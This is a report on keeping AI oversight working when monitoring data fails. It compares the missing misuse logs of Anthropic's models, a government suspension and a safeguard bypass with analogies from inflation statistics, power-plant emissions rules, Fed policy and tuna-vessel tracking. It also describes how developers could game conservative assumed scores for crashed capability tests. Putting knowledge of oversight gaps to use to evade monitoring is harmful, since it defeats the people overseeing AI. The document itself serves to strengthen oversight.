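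Whether withdrawal was still worth it depends on how much more attackers could have done with these models than with the ones they already had. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) maintains that the demonstrated bypass was used to find only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, withdrawal achieved little. If the bypass unlocked much more of the models' hacking ability, attackers might have gained capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. The public evidence doesn't settle the question. The government's letter gave no details, and some executives who signed the open letter had themselves warned about an earlier Mythos model in April.

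Under the fallback, new sessions in Anthropic's own products ran on the customer's default model or on the older Opus 4.8, according to 9to5Mac. People who opened a new chat therefore got a fail-degraded service. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Requests from other companies' software also failed, so programs built around Fable 5 stopped working until their engineers switched models.

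On 26 June, the government let selected US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Defenders spent two weeks without either model before anyone arranged partial access. If Anthropic and the government had already agreed on a list of trusted defenders and built a way to limit access to those on it, they could have started with a partial shutdown that let those defenders keep working. The same list would help if Anthropic lost its logs of misuse, particularly if the defenders kept their own logs.

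### Backups that fail together

An overseer can avoid some of these choices by having backup sources of information. Suppose it has three sources and wants at least two working, so that it can compare them. Each is unavailable 1% of the time, or about three and a half days a year, and they fail independently. Then:

chance that fewer than two work = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The factor of three counts the possible pairs of failed sources, and 0.01³ is the chance that all three are down. At least two sources are therefore down about 0.03% of the time, or less than three hours a year, so oversight with these backups is close to fail-operational.

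A common-cause failure is a single event that disables all three sources together. If such an event is in effect 0.1% of the time, it causes nearly nine hours of blackout a year, more than three times as much as the independent failures, and raises the total to about 0.13% of the time. A fourth independent source would reduce the total only to 0.10%, because the common cause would disable that source too. Keeping three sources and halving the time the common cause is in effect would reduce the total to 0.08%.

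Outside evaluators can seem to be independent backups while relying on the same data. Suppose three evaluators have their own staff and methods, and each is out of action 1% of the time, but all of them read the same developer's logs. If the logs are also missing 1% of the time, the overseer has fewer than two working evaluators about 1.03% of the time, roughly 35 times the figure for independent sources. A single evaluator who needed those logs would be unavailable about 2% of the time, so hiring two more only halves the time that oversight is unavailable.

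The calculation also assumes that everyone notices when the logs are missing, but on Anthropic's contractor platforms nobody did for almost a year. Three evaluators relying on those logs could all have reported finding no misuse, and a regulator might have taken their agreement as strong confirmation. Evaluators embedded in the company might have spotted the gap sooner, but they too would have needed another record to find it.

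Different evaluators therefore need different records, such as transcripts that customers keep or network traffic that a data centre operator stores. To look for shared weaknesses, an overseer can have the developer withhold one log from every evaluator for a day without warning them, then count how many can still do their work.

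## Replacing missing data with an assumed value

When the backups fail too, an overseer may still need a number. Nobody can calculate a year's inflation or a power plant's annual pollution with values missing, so someone has to assume them. Carry-forward uses the last value observed, while conservative substitution uses a value chosen to overstate the risk. US government rules use carry-forward for consumer prices and conservative substitution for power plants.

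### A month without rents

The US consumer price index tracks what households pay for goods and services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles it, could not collect prices while much of the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. When collection restarted, BLS decided not to collect October's prices retroactively. Its surveys don't rely on people's memories, and it lacked the staff to collect two months of data in two weeks, according to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*.

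Under its existing procedure, BLS estimates a missing price from how the prices of similar items moved that month. If it has no prices for similar items, it carries forward the last price it collected. Usually only a few prices are missing at a time, but in October the whole survey was missing. BLS had no prices to compare, so it carried forward the last price for every surveyed item.

For most goods the error was brief. BLS repeated September's prices for October, then compared them with the real prices it collected in November, so the November index caught up. The error in rents lasted until April 2026 because BLS surveys each rented home in its sample only every six months. It divides the sample into six panels, surveying the first in January and July, the second in February and August, and so on. Each month, BLS calculates the ratio of rents in that month's panel to their level six months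 earlier, then takes the sixth root to get a monthly rate. If the rents have risen by 1.81%, the index rises by 0.3%, because 1.003⁶ ≈ 1.0181.

The October panel had last reported in April. BLS used the panel's April rents for October, which made the six-month change zero and left the rent index at its September level. Owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, comes from the same survey, so it did not change either. It makes up about a quarter of the whole price index.

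Suppose rents rise by 0.3% every month. The index misses October's rise, then goes up normally from November to March as the other five panels report, so it stays 0.3% too low through March. In April, BLS surveys the October panel again and compares its rents with the copied ones, which are really a year old. The calculation treats twelve months of increases as six, so the sixth root gives a monthly rise of 0.6%, and the index catches up all at once.

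The real figures followed this pattern. Rent and owners' equivalent rent both rose by 0.5% in April 2026, after rising by 0.2% and 0.3% in March, according to BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Haver Analytics (2026) estimated that the catch-up probably added 0.1 percentage points to April's core inflation, which excludes food and energy. The assumption therefore misled people following the annual change in rents for six months, when that figure was too low, and people following the monthly change in April, when it showed a false jump.

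### Why BLS refused to improvise

BLS assumed that October prices were unchanged, though it called this "an unlikely economic reality" and did not believe that rents had stopped rising. It gave three reasons. A last-minute, untested judgement might have looked like manipulation. Its computer systems could run only the existing procedure, and changing them would have delayed the November index and later ones. A new method of this importance would also have needed expert review, public notice and a comment period.

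The first reason seems the strongest. Many wage agreements and pension plans follow the index, and the Federal Reserve was setting interest rates during the same blackout. An agency that picked a new formula then would have had trouble proving that it hadn't chosen the formula to get a particular result. The other two reasons mostly show that BLS needed a better rule before October. The Intersecretariat Working Group on Price Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2020), international guidance for the pandemic, had already warned that carry-forward biases an index towards no change and accepted it only as a last resort. BLS did use it as a last resort, but its procedure had no step between applying that month's change in similar rents and assuming no change at all.

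Economists noticed at once. Fortune (2025) quoted Diane Swonk, who had expected housing inflation to cool but found the reported drop "a little bit too much". In May 2026, BLS published a comparison of its official figures with those produced by other ways of filling the gap. The table gives the result for owners' equivalent rent.

| Method | Assumption about October 2025 | How far the official 12-month change fell below this estimate |
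|---|---|---|
| Interpolate | The average of the September and November changes | 0.28 points |
| Backcast | The same change as in November | 0.35 points |
| Forecast | The October panel's average change since April 2021 | 0.43 points |
| Categorical average | Each home's rent rises, falls or stays the same at random, in line with the panel's history | 0.48 points |
| Categorical average, adjusted for ageing homes | As above, with an allowance for wear | 0.61 points |

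These gaps lasted from October to March and closed in April. Given the weights of the two rent measures, they lowered overall annual inflation by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points. The alternatives are also estimates. The first two rely on neighbouring months, when rents were rising slowly, and the others on years when rents were rising fast. But they all put rent inflation above the official figure, so the direction of the error is much clearer than its size.

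BLS at least kept the assumption visible by printing a dash for October in its tables instead of the carried-forward value. When it later needed an October figure to adjust prices for seasonal patterns, it used an average of September and November. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) filled the gap with estimates from the bank's own forecasting model and stated that they were not official readings. Different uses can justify different assumptions, provided nobody mistakes an assumed value for a measurement. The missing October value also affected the October 2026 release, in which BLS could not publish 12-month changes for most items because it had no October 2025 index for comparison.

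### Power plants that pay for gaps

US power plants face a much harsher rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits their total sulphur dioxide emissions by issuing tradable one-ton allowances. A plant needs enough allowances to cover its emissions for the year, so it has to account for every hour it runs. If the instruments that measure the gas in its chimney fail and it has no approved backup, the plant must report substitute values under Part 75 of the federal environmental regulations. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) describes these values as "conservatively high".

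How high the assumed value is depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the plant's last 8,760 operating hours (one full year of running) with valid data. Suppose a coal plant's monitor fails for 30 hours. It read 400 parts per million (ppm) in the hour before the gap and the hour after. In the last 720 hours of valid data, the 90th percentile was 460 ppm, the 95th percentile was 500 ppm and the highest reading was 620 ppm. The maximum potential concentration, a worst case that depends on the plant's fuel, is 1,500 ppm. The table applies to this example the tiers in *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, from eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

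| Monitor availability | Short gap | Longer gap | Value for this 30-hour gap | Emissions charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | Higher of that average and the 90th percentile | 460 ppm | 28.6 tons |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | Higher of that average and the 95th percentile | 500 ppm | 31.1 tons |
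| 80% to below 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading | 620 ppm | 38.6 tons |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential | Maximum potential | 1,500 ppm | 93.4 tons |

The last column assumes that 25 million cubic feet of gas leave the chimney every hour. At that flow, 500 ppm equals 2,075 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025). If the plant actually stayed at 400 ppm, it emitted 24.9 tons during the gap. A plant with a reliable monitor therefore loses fewer than four allowances because of the gap, and one with a very unreliable monitor loses more than 68.

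Availability also changes during the gap, because the plant recalculates it every hour. If it starts at 95.2%, and the old hours dropping out of the calculation all had valid data, it falls below 95% after about 18 hours. The plant then substitutes 500 ppm instead of 460 for each remaining hour of the gap.

Part 75 also covers monitors that still produce readings when those readings can't be trusted. If a plant misses the deadline for a required check of its monitor, later readings don't count until the monitor passes. If EPA rejects a new monitor during its review, the plant must replace all readings since the date of provisional certification with maximum potential values. EPA is more lenient when the instrument works and only the main computer fails. The plant can store the raw readings on a separate device and process them later, much as Anthropic used surviving transcripts to reconstruct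 what happened on its contractor platforms.

### Relief for plants with working controls

Many plants use scrubbers or similar equipment to remove sulphur dioxide from the gas before it leaves the chimney. When the monitor at one of these plants fails, the scrubber may have failed too. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* lets these plants use the ordinary tiers only for hours when other records, such as readings from the scrubber, show that it was working properly. A plant with neither that evidence nor a monitor measuring the gas before it is cleaned must report the maximum potential concentration. For the plant in the example, that is 1,500 ppm, even if its monitor has worked 99% of the time.

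Plants with good evidence can report lower values in the bottom two tiers. Suppose the 620 ppm reading came while the scrubber was off, and the highest reading with it on was 540 ppm. At 85% availability, the plant can report 540 ppm instead of 620. Below 80%, it reports either the maximum concentration it expects with the scrubber on (say, 600 ppm) or 1.25 times the highest reading with it on (675 ppm), whichever is higher. In this example it reports 675 ppm, which is less than half of 1,500.

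Without the requirement for evidence, a plant whose scrubber broke and whose gas rose to 1,200 ppm could save money by letting its monitor fail too and reporting 460. EPA has also loosened the rule where it was too strict. In 2002 it let plants that burn several fuels calculate substitute values separately for each fuel, and in 2008 it added the relief for the bottom two tiers.

The rule seems to have worked, though EPA has no comparison group of plants without it. From 2015 to 2019, plants measured 99.4% of the hourly data they reported, according to EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2021). They substituted values for 0.9% of sulphur dioxide hours. Across all types of measurement, about 42% of the substituted hours used the methods that EPA considers most likely to overstate emissions, so plants with bad monitors are penalized for them.

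### Choosing which way to be wrong

Carrying the last observed value forward is biased whenever the missing quantity has a trend. If the quantity rises by 2 points a month, the assumed value is 2 points too low after one month and 6 points too low after three. If the quantity falls, the assumed value is too high. Nobody chooses the direction of the error, because it depends on the trend. The method is unbiased only if rises and falls cancel out.

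With conservative substitution, the regulator openly chooses which error to accept. A plant that loses data will probably overstate its emissions, and it can reduce the overstatement by maintaining its monitor. This works because EPA would rather have emissions overstated than understated. BLS has no such preference, because an inflation figure that is too high overcharges whoever pays an inflation-linked pension, and one that is too low underpays the pensioner. BLS also had no company to motivate, because the shutdown caused the gap in its data.

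Whether a cautious substitute value is high or low depends on how the value is used. Plants use oxygen readings to work out how much fuel they burned, and less leftover oxygen implies more fuel, so Part 75 requires them to fill gaps in oxygen data with low values. In AI oversight, it would be cautious to assume a high value for a model's ability to plan a cyberattack and a low value for the share of attacks its filters catch.

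Like carry-forward, the upper three tiers of Part 75 have the weakness of relying on past data. The 90th percentile of last month's readings is a cautious guess only if this month resembles last month. That assumption is reasonable for a plant burning the same coal in the same boiler, but much less so for AI models.

### A missing test of dangerous capability

Suppose a developer gives every new model the same test of hacking ability, scored from 0 to 100, and adds stronger safeguards to any model that scores 65 or higher. Its last four models scored 38, 43, 52 and 57. The test crashes on the fifth model, and the developer wants to release the model anyway.

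| Rule | Assumed score | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward | 57 | No |
| Highest past score | 57 | No |
| Last score plus the average rise | 63 | No |
| Last score plus the largest rise | 66 | Yes |
| Top of the scale | 100 | Yes |

Carry-forward assumes that the new model is no better at hacking than the old one, although the developer presumably trained it to be better at many things. Part 75's third tier has the same problem because, when scores keep rising, the highest past score is the latest one, and the 90th percentile can't be higher than that. A rule for evaluations should therefore make a conservative assumption about how much scores rise between models rather than about the scores themselves.

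The tiers could work much as they do for power plants. A developer that almost always completes its tests could add the average rise, and one with a patchy record would have to add the largest. A developer that often fails to produce results would have to assume the model had crossed the threshold. Developers could be exempted from the last tier if separate records showed that their safeguards had worked throughout the gap. Anthropic could not easily have shown this for its contractor platforms, because the logs were off too.

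If the new model has completed other tests, the developer can also adapt BLS's preferred first step and look at how similar abilities changed. If the model's coding scores rose one and a half times as much as usual, applying the same ratio to hacking gives a rise of 9.5 points and an assumed score of 66.5. This is probably better than relying on history alone, because it uses evidence about the new model, but it assumes that coding and hacking improve together. It also fails when a fault loses the results of the whole set of tests, just as BLS had no similar rents to copy in October.

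The comparison with power plants has several limits. Sulphur dioxide is measured on an agreed scale, so 500 ppm means the same concentration at every plant, and EPA can convert it into tons. Nobody can convert a hacking score of 57 into expected harm or compare it directly with a 57 on another developer's test. Even on one test, a rise from 57 to 66 might reflect completing a few more routine tasks or carrying out the first original attack. Test saturation adds to the problem. A rule that projected the next model's score from the recent 1.5-point rise in Anthropic's capability index would be little better than carry-forward.

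Dangerous capability also has no natural maximum. The sulphur in a plant's fuel limits what can come out of the chimney, but two models that both get the maximum score of 100 on a test may differ greatly in what they can do. The nearest equivalent to 1,500 ppm is probably the highest risk category in the developer's own safety policy, with all the safeguards that category requires. Those safeguards could be very expensive, and if some of them don't exist yet, the assumption amounts to a ban. An overseer would then come under pressure to waive it after every crashed test. The middle tiers matter for this reason, even if their numbers are rough.

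But the middle tiers can be gamed. A developer that privately expects its model to score 75 would rather accept an assumed 66 than run the test. EPA limits this by requiring independent evidence about the scrubber, and an AI overseer could ask for the model's results on related tests before allowing anything below the highest category.

Evaluations are also too infrequent for Part 75's availability tiers. A plant has thousands of hourly readings, so its availability percentage is meaningful. A developer that runs four major tests a year and misses one has an availability of 75%, which would put it in the bottom tier. It would need five years of tests at that rate for a single miss to leave it at 95%. The tiers would better suit logs from automated monitors, which arrive continuously, so an overseer could count missing hours as EPA does.

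Unlike a missed smoke reading, a missed evaluation can be made up later if the developer keeps a copy of the model. The developer can repair the test and run it next week, so it needs the assumed score only until then. What it does in the meantime matters more than the exact score. If it keeps the model in-house with strong safeguards, a wrong guess causes a delay. The error in the rent index went away in April, but a developer that publishes a model for download based on an assumed score of 57 can't recall the copies if the real test comes back at 70.

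## How central banks act when data are missing

The Bureau of Labor Statistics could use assumed prices for the missing October 2025 data, but the Federal Reserve still had to set an actual interest rate. The Fed, the US central bank, aims for maximum employment and stable prices, with an inflation target of 2%. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. Cutting the rate makes borrowing cheaper, which supports hiring but can raise inflation. In autumn 2025 hiring was weak, which was a reason to cut, but inflation was about 2.8%, above the target, which was a reason to leave the rate unchanged.

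A committee with 12 voting members sets the rate. It meets eight times a year and can call extra meetings, according to Kiplinger's *October Fed Meeting* (2025). The meeting of 28–29 October fell in the middle of the 43-day government shutdown. The next, on 9–10 December, came after the government reopened but before most of the missing statistics arrived.

### What the Fed could still see

The September jobs report was due on 3 October and came out on 20 November. BLS cancelled the October report. It planned to publish October's payroll figures with November's, but nobody had carried out the October household survey, which produces the unemployment rate. The first new jobs and price reports after the reopening covered November and were due on 16 and 18 December, according to BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* (2025). The December meeting ended about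 a week too early to use them.

BLS made one exception during the shutdown, publishing September's consumer prices in October because the Social Security Administration needed them to set the next year's benefits on time, according to Kitco's *US to publish September CPI report this month despite government shutdown* (2025). In October the committee had a recent official inflation figure but no official jobs report after August's. In December it had September's jobs report but still no official inflation figure after September's.

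Jobs data had many substitutes. State governments kept reporting claims for unemployment benefits, the job site Indeed counted vacancies, and ADP, a large payroll company, published a monthly estimate of employment. There were fewer substitutes for the government's price data. In MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell's Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025), Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, mentioned price data from Adobe and other companies but said they didn't replace the government's. He thought the Fed would notice a material change in the economy, but not the details.

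Even the private substitutes for official jobs data disagreed. For September, ADP estimated that employers had cut 32,000 jobs. Revelio Labs, which uses online professional profiles, estimated that they had added 60,000, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026). Private companies also struggle to measure unemployment, because payroll records don't show who is looking for work and who has given up.

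Many private estimates are calibrated against official ones. ADP, for example, adjusts its employment counts once a year to match a government census of employers. A six-week shutdown hardly affects that adjustment, but a blackout lasting a year or two would leave ADP with nothing to check its counts against. Private estimates like ADP's would still be published, but they would slowly become less accurate.

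### A backup that vanished first

When the shutdown began, the Fed had already lost its best private source of jobs data, ADP, which handles pay for about a fifth of private-sector workers. ADP had given the Fed anonymised payroll data for free since at least 2018, and Fed staff used them to build a weekly measure of employment, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *The Fed just lost a key data feed on the job market*. The data were more detailed than ADP's public figures, according to Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025).

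On 28 August 2025 Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, cited the weekly measure in a speech. ADP then stopped sharing the data, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Fed's Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025). Sources told The American Prospect that the company was unhappy with the disclosure. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to ADP about the decision and cited reports that Powell had urgently asked the company to reverse it.

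ADP hasn't confirmed that the speech was the reason it stopped sharing data with the Fed. Erica Groshen, a former head of BLS, suggested other possible reasons to Roytburg. ADP might have found a fault in its data, its investors might have asked why it was giving the data away, or it might not have wanted to seem to influence the central bank. In late October ADP began publishing a weekly estimate for everyone, but its chief economist declined to explain why it had stopped sharing data with the Fed, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed*.

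If the reports are right, the Fed lost a source partly because an official was open about using it. AI overseers could easily lose sources the same way. If a regulator relies on records that a cloud company shares voluntarily, the company may withdraw them the first time the regulator cites them to justify a decision. A contract could settle in advance what the regulator may say in public and how much notice the company must give before it stops sharing records.

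The loss mattered because the private data had been useful. In 2026, economists tested payroll, retirement account and bank account data against the official reports. They found that combining the two improved forecasts of job growth, and concluded that the Fed would probably have cut rates sooner in 2025 if it had used both, according to Reuters' *Blend of private and official data would better guide the Fed* (2026). Some of the economists work for ADP, Vanguard and JPMorgan, which supplied the data, so they have an interest in the findings, but they also said private data could only supplement official reports. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, has set up a task force on the quality and timeliness of economic data, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

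### Two cuts and an argument about fog

In October the committee voted 10–2 to cut the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75–4%. Stephen Miran wanted a cut of half a point and Jeffrey Schmid wanted none. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025) for that meeting record that many participants wanted to be "deliberate", given risks on both sides and the shortage of data. Several others thought the remaining indicators were still useful.

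At the press conference afterwards, a reporter asked Powell whether a longer shutdown would make the Fed more cautious in December. "What do you do if you're driving in the fog?" Powell replied. "You slow down." He said that he wasn't committing to this and that others might see it differently, but many people took it as a hint that the Fed would not cut rates in December.

Waller disagreed on television, saying that fog might be a reason to slow down but not to pull over, and that the Fed should continue cutting rates. On 17 November, Waller (2025) argued in *The case for continuing rate cuts* that the remaining data gave an "imperfect but perfectly actionable" picture. ADP's public figures showed a net gain of only 6,500 jobs a month in September and October, more people were staying on unemployment benefits, and surveys suggested that jobs were getting harder to find. He had also been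 right that summer to distrust strong official jobs figures because businesses were telling him they had stopped hiring. BLS later revised average monthly job growth for the second quarter from 150,000 to 64,000.

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, wanted to wait. He told Hoffman (2025), in *Government shutdown shifts risks to inflation, not jobs, where Fed is half-blind*, that the Fed had "one eye covered". He would see the labour market worsen in benefit claims and ADP's reports, but he wouldn't see inflation worsen until the government's data came back. Inflation had been above target for four and a half years and had recently been rising, so he wanted to be most careful about the risk he couldn't see.

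In December the committee voted 9–3 to cut rates by another quarter point, to 3.5–3.75%. Miran again wanted a larger cut and Schmid again wanted none. Goolsbee, who had supported the October cut, joined Schmid. He wrote in *Statement from Chicago Fed President Austan Goolsbee on FOMC Dissent* (2025) that waiting until the new year would have brought fresh data at little added risk, though he would have judged differently if the labour market were deteriorating rapidly.

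The blackout seems to have changed few minds. Waller had been calling for cuts since the summer. Axios' *Government data blackout is fueling the Fed's rate cut rift* observed that members worried about inflation seemed to be using the missing data to support the caution they already favoured. Goolsbee is the clearest exception, because he gave the lack of data as a main reason for his dissent.

Goolsbee and Waller disagreed mainly about whether the next few reports could change the decision. Waller thought it unlikely that any data due in the following weeks would change his mind, and if he was right, there was no reason to wait for them. Goolsbee thought the inflation figures could matter a great deal. But Powell warned in December that the returning data might be "distorted" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference*, 2025), and they were. Because the October prices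 were missing, a January decision would have relied on a figure that understated the inflation Goolsbee was worried about.

### How strongly to act on an estimate

In economists' standard model for this kind of problem, doubling a policy doubles its effect (the model is linear), and the harm from missing the target grows with the square of the miss (it is quadratic). Missing by 2 is four times as bad as missing by 1, and overshooting is as bad as undershooting by the same amount.

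Suppose first that the Fed knows exactly what a rate cut does but isn't sure how much help the economy needs. Its best estimate of the need is m, the variance of that estimate is v, and it supplies an amount of help p. Then:

expected cost = (m − p)² + v

The Fed's choice of policy p doesn't affect v, the variance of its estimate m. In this model, the Fed should therefore set p equal to m, as if the estimate were certain, and greater uncertainty shouldn't make it more cautious. Economists call this certainty equivalence, and Herbert Simon proved a version of it in 1956.

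Data quality still matters because it affects the estimate. Suppose the Fed thought the need was 1, and then a private index suggests 3. If the index and the earlier estimate are equally reliable, the new estimate should be 2. The Fed should then act fully on 2. It already discounted the index when it updated the estimate, so it should not discount it again when it sets the rate.

William Brainard reached a different answer in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967) by making the effect of the policy uncertain. Let one unit of policy have an average effect of a, with variance s², and let the target be y. Then:

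expected cost = (ap − y)² + s²p²

A larger policy now adds uncertainty of its own, through the second term. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best policy:

p = ay ÷ (a² + s²)

If a = 1, s = 0.5 and y = 1, the best setting is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. If the Fed were sure of its policy's effect, it would choose 1. The table compares four settings. In the middle column, the economy is equally likely to need 0 or 2 units of help. In the last column, the economy needs exactly 1 unit, but each unit of policy is equally likely to supply 0.5 or 1.5 units of help.

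| Policy setting | Expected cost when the need is uncertain | Expected cost when the effect is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Even when a policy's effect is uncertain, doing nothing produces five times the expected loss of the best setting. Brainard's result therefore supports a smaller policy response rather than none.

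The shutdown mostly created uncertainty about the state of the economy, not about what a rate cut does, which favours Waller's view that the Fed should act on its best estimate. But there was some uncertainty about the effect of a cut too, because hiring could have slowed either because employers wanted fewer workers or because lower immigration meant that fewer were available. Cheaper loans help much more with weak demand for workers than with a shortage of them. Powell said in October that some people doubted for this reason whether the Fed's tools could do much about the slowdown. The missing household survey would have helped to tell the two causes apart, so the blackout gave the committee some reason to make smaller cuts, though a weaker one than the fog metaphor suggests.

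### When uncertainty calls for more

Some kinds of uncertainty justify a stronger response. Ulf Söderström showed in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) that a central bank may need to fight inflation harder when it doesn't know how long inflation will last.

Suppose inflation is one point too high. If the central bank removes p points of it, the loss from unemployment is p², and the remaining 1 − p points cause a loss of (1 − p)² this year. A share of those remaining points carries over to next year and adds a loss equal to the square of the amount carried over. If the bank knows that half will carry over, it minimises the total loss by removing 0.56 points. If all or none will carry over, with equal chances, the average is still half, but the best response rises to 0.60 points. Because the losses are squared, full carry-over raises the expected loss by more than no carry-over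 lowers it, and the bank can reduce this effect by removing more inflation now.

The risk of persistent inflation gives Goolsbee a better argument for waiting than poor visibility alone does. Nobody knew whether the inflation caused by new tariffs would fade or persist, and without price data the Fed would have been slow to find out. But a weak labour market can persist too. Most participants at the December meeting thought a cut would help prevent a major deterioration, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025). Axios quoted a note from analysts at the investment firm Evercore ISI, who wrote that "slowing down is as risky as speeding up" when the risks on both sides are comparable.

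In *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (2002), Marc Giannoni found that, in a common model of the economy, a policymaker who plans for the worst case instead of the average may need to act more strongly. Whether to do less when data are missing therefore depends on what is uncertain and how bad each mistake would be.

### When waiting is worth the cost

None of these models covers a step that can't be undone. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that it can be right to delay an irreversible step, even when its expected benefit is positive, if better information is coming.

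Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, but its test for dangerous capabilities has stopped working. There is an 80% chance that the model is safe and publishing brings a benefit of 10, and a 20% chance that it is unsafe and publishing does harm of 30. Publishing now has an expected value of 8 − 6, or 2. Suppose the developer can instead repair the test in a month and publish only if the model passes, and the delay does harm of 1. If the repaired test is always right, waiting has an expected value of 8 − 1, or 7. If the test catches only half of unsafe models, the expected value of waiting is 4, which is still higher than that of publishing now.

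Suppose the developer offers the model only through its own servers and can withdraw it after the test. If an unsafe model does harm of 3 in that month instead of 30, releasing it immediately is worth 8 − 0.6, or 7.4, slightly more than waiting. The case for waiting is nearly always weaker when a mistake can be reversed. But withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo permanent harms, such as a stolen database or a death.

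A rate cut is closer to the hosted model, because the Fed could have raised the rate again in January, or sooner at an extra meeting. Reversing a cut still has downsides. A cut takes months to work through the economy, and several participants in December worried that people might read another one as a weaker commitment to the inflation target. But waiting seven weeks and cutting by a quarter point were both fairly small risks. Powell said he could make a case for either side, which seems about right.

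### From interest rates to AI

Goolsbee's habit of judging each indicator by its substitutes is the most useful lesson for AI oversight. Suppose a developer loses both its count of customers' attempts at fraud and its test of whether a model can help make a pathogen. Banks and victims will report a rise in fraud fairly quickly, so the developer can probably keep serving customers while it repairs the count. Outsiders probably won't notice that the model's knowledge of pathogens has improved until someone misuses it. The developer should therefore be much more careful about losing the pathogen test, even if both indicators failed for the same reason.

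An AI oversight team can prepare before it loses monitoring data. For each indicator, it could list the possible substitutes, who controls them and what is needed to calibrate them. It could also compare the substitutes with the real indicator while both are available, as the economists did with the payroll and bank data. This could show whether two substitutes disagree as much as ADP and Revelio did before the team relies on either.

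Brainard's result needs more care when applied to AI. "Do less" has a clear meaning for a central bank deciding how far to cut. In AI it could mean releasing a model to fewer people or using weaker safeguards, which have opposite effects on risk. In Brainard's model, too much protection is also as bad as too little. If a shortfall is instead four times as bad as an excess of the same size, the best setting in the example where each unit supplies 0.5 or 1.5 rises from 0.8 to about 1.08, so doubt about whether a safeguard works becomes a reason to use more of it.

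Brainard also considered policymakers with several tools, a case that fits AI better. Suppose a developer has two safeguards, each as uncertain as the policy in the table, and counts both kinds of miss equally. If the safeguards' errors are independent, setting each at 0.44 lowers the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.11. The gain shrinks if both safeguards depend on the same logs.

The comparison with the Fed also fails for unreleased models. The Fed has no neutral option, because a rate that it leaves alone keeps affecting mortgages and hiring. Waller worried that the existing rate was already weighing on the economy. A developer has something close to a neutral option for a model that it hasn't released, since stored weights do nothing. But a developer whose model is already in use is in the Fed's position, because a model left running without a monitor keeps acting on the world.

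The economy also changes slowly enough for old data to stay useful. Unemployment rose by 0.3 points between June and September 2025, so September's figure was still a reasonable guide in December. An AI evaluation from three months ago, by contrast, may describe a model that the developer has since replaced or connected to new tools. Decisions about AI models can also change quickly. The withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so an overseer that met every six weeks could have missed it entirely.

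## Time limits on operating without a working monitor

Measurements go out of date, so an overseer has to decide how long an activity can continue after its monitor fails. Regulators of tuna fishing and nuclear power set that limit in advance.

### Thirty days for a tuna boat

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) manages tuna and other migratory fish. Vessels that fish for them beyond their own national waters must carry a satellite unit that reports their position automatically. On 19 May 2026, 1,850 vessels were reporting, according to WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Commission Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026).

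The current rule for a failed unit, in WCPFC's *CMM 2014-02 9a VMS SSPs 5.4*, has four steps:

1. The commission's secretariat misses two scheduled positions in a row from a vessel on the high seas and tries to restore automatic reporting.
2. If all reasonable attempts fail, the secretariat notifies the flag state, the country where the vessel is registered. The flag state tells the captain to report the vessel's position manually every six hours.
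3. If automatic reporting hasn't resumed after 30 days of manual reporting, the flag state orders the vessel to stop fishing, stow its gear and return to port immediately.
4. The vessel can fish on the high seas again only after the secretariat confirms that the unit works.

In exceptional circumstances, such as a satellite fault or engine trouble that delays the return to port, the flag state can allow another 15 days. The captain must then report every four hours, and the flag state must explain the extension to the secretariat.

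Manual reports are a poor substitute for a working monitor. A vessel travelling at 10 knots covers 60 nautical miles in six hours, and a captain who has fished somewhere illegal can report a different position. The deadline limits how long the commission must rely on the captain's reports.

But the 30 days run from the start of manual reporting, not from the last automatic position. If the secretariat and the flag state take two weeks to establish that the unit has failed, the vessel can fish for about 44 days without a working unit. Since June 2025, flag states have received a daily email listing vessels that have missed two reports. Some members were unsure whether this email started manual reporting, according to WCPFC's *Proposed Updates to the VMS Standards, Specifications and Procedures* (2026). The draft *Standards, Specifications and Procedures (SSP) for the Fishing Vessel Monitoring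 System (VMS)* (WCPFC, 2026) clarifies that the email doesn't start manual reporting and that the secretariat will contact the flag state separately.

The United States avoids this delay for its own vessels. NOAA Fisheries' *Manual Position Reporting Requirements for U.S. Vessel Operators in the Pacific Islands* tells operators to start manual reports as soon as they discover the failure, without waiting for an official notice. This seems better, though it still depends on the crew noticing the failure.

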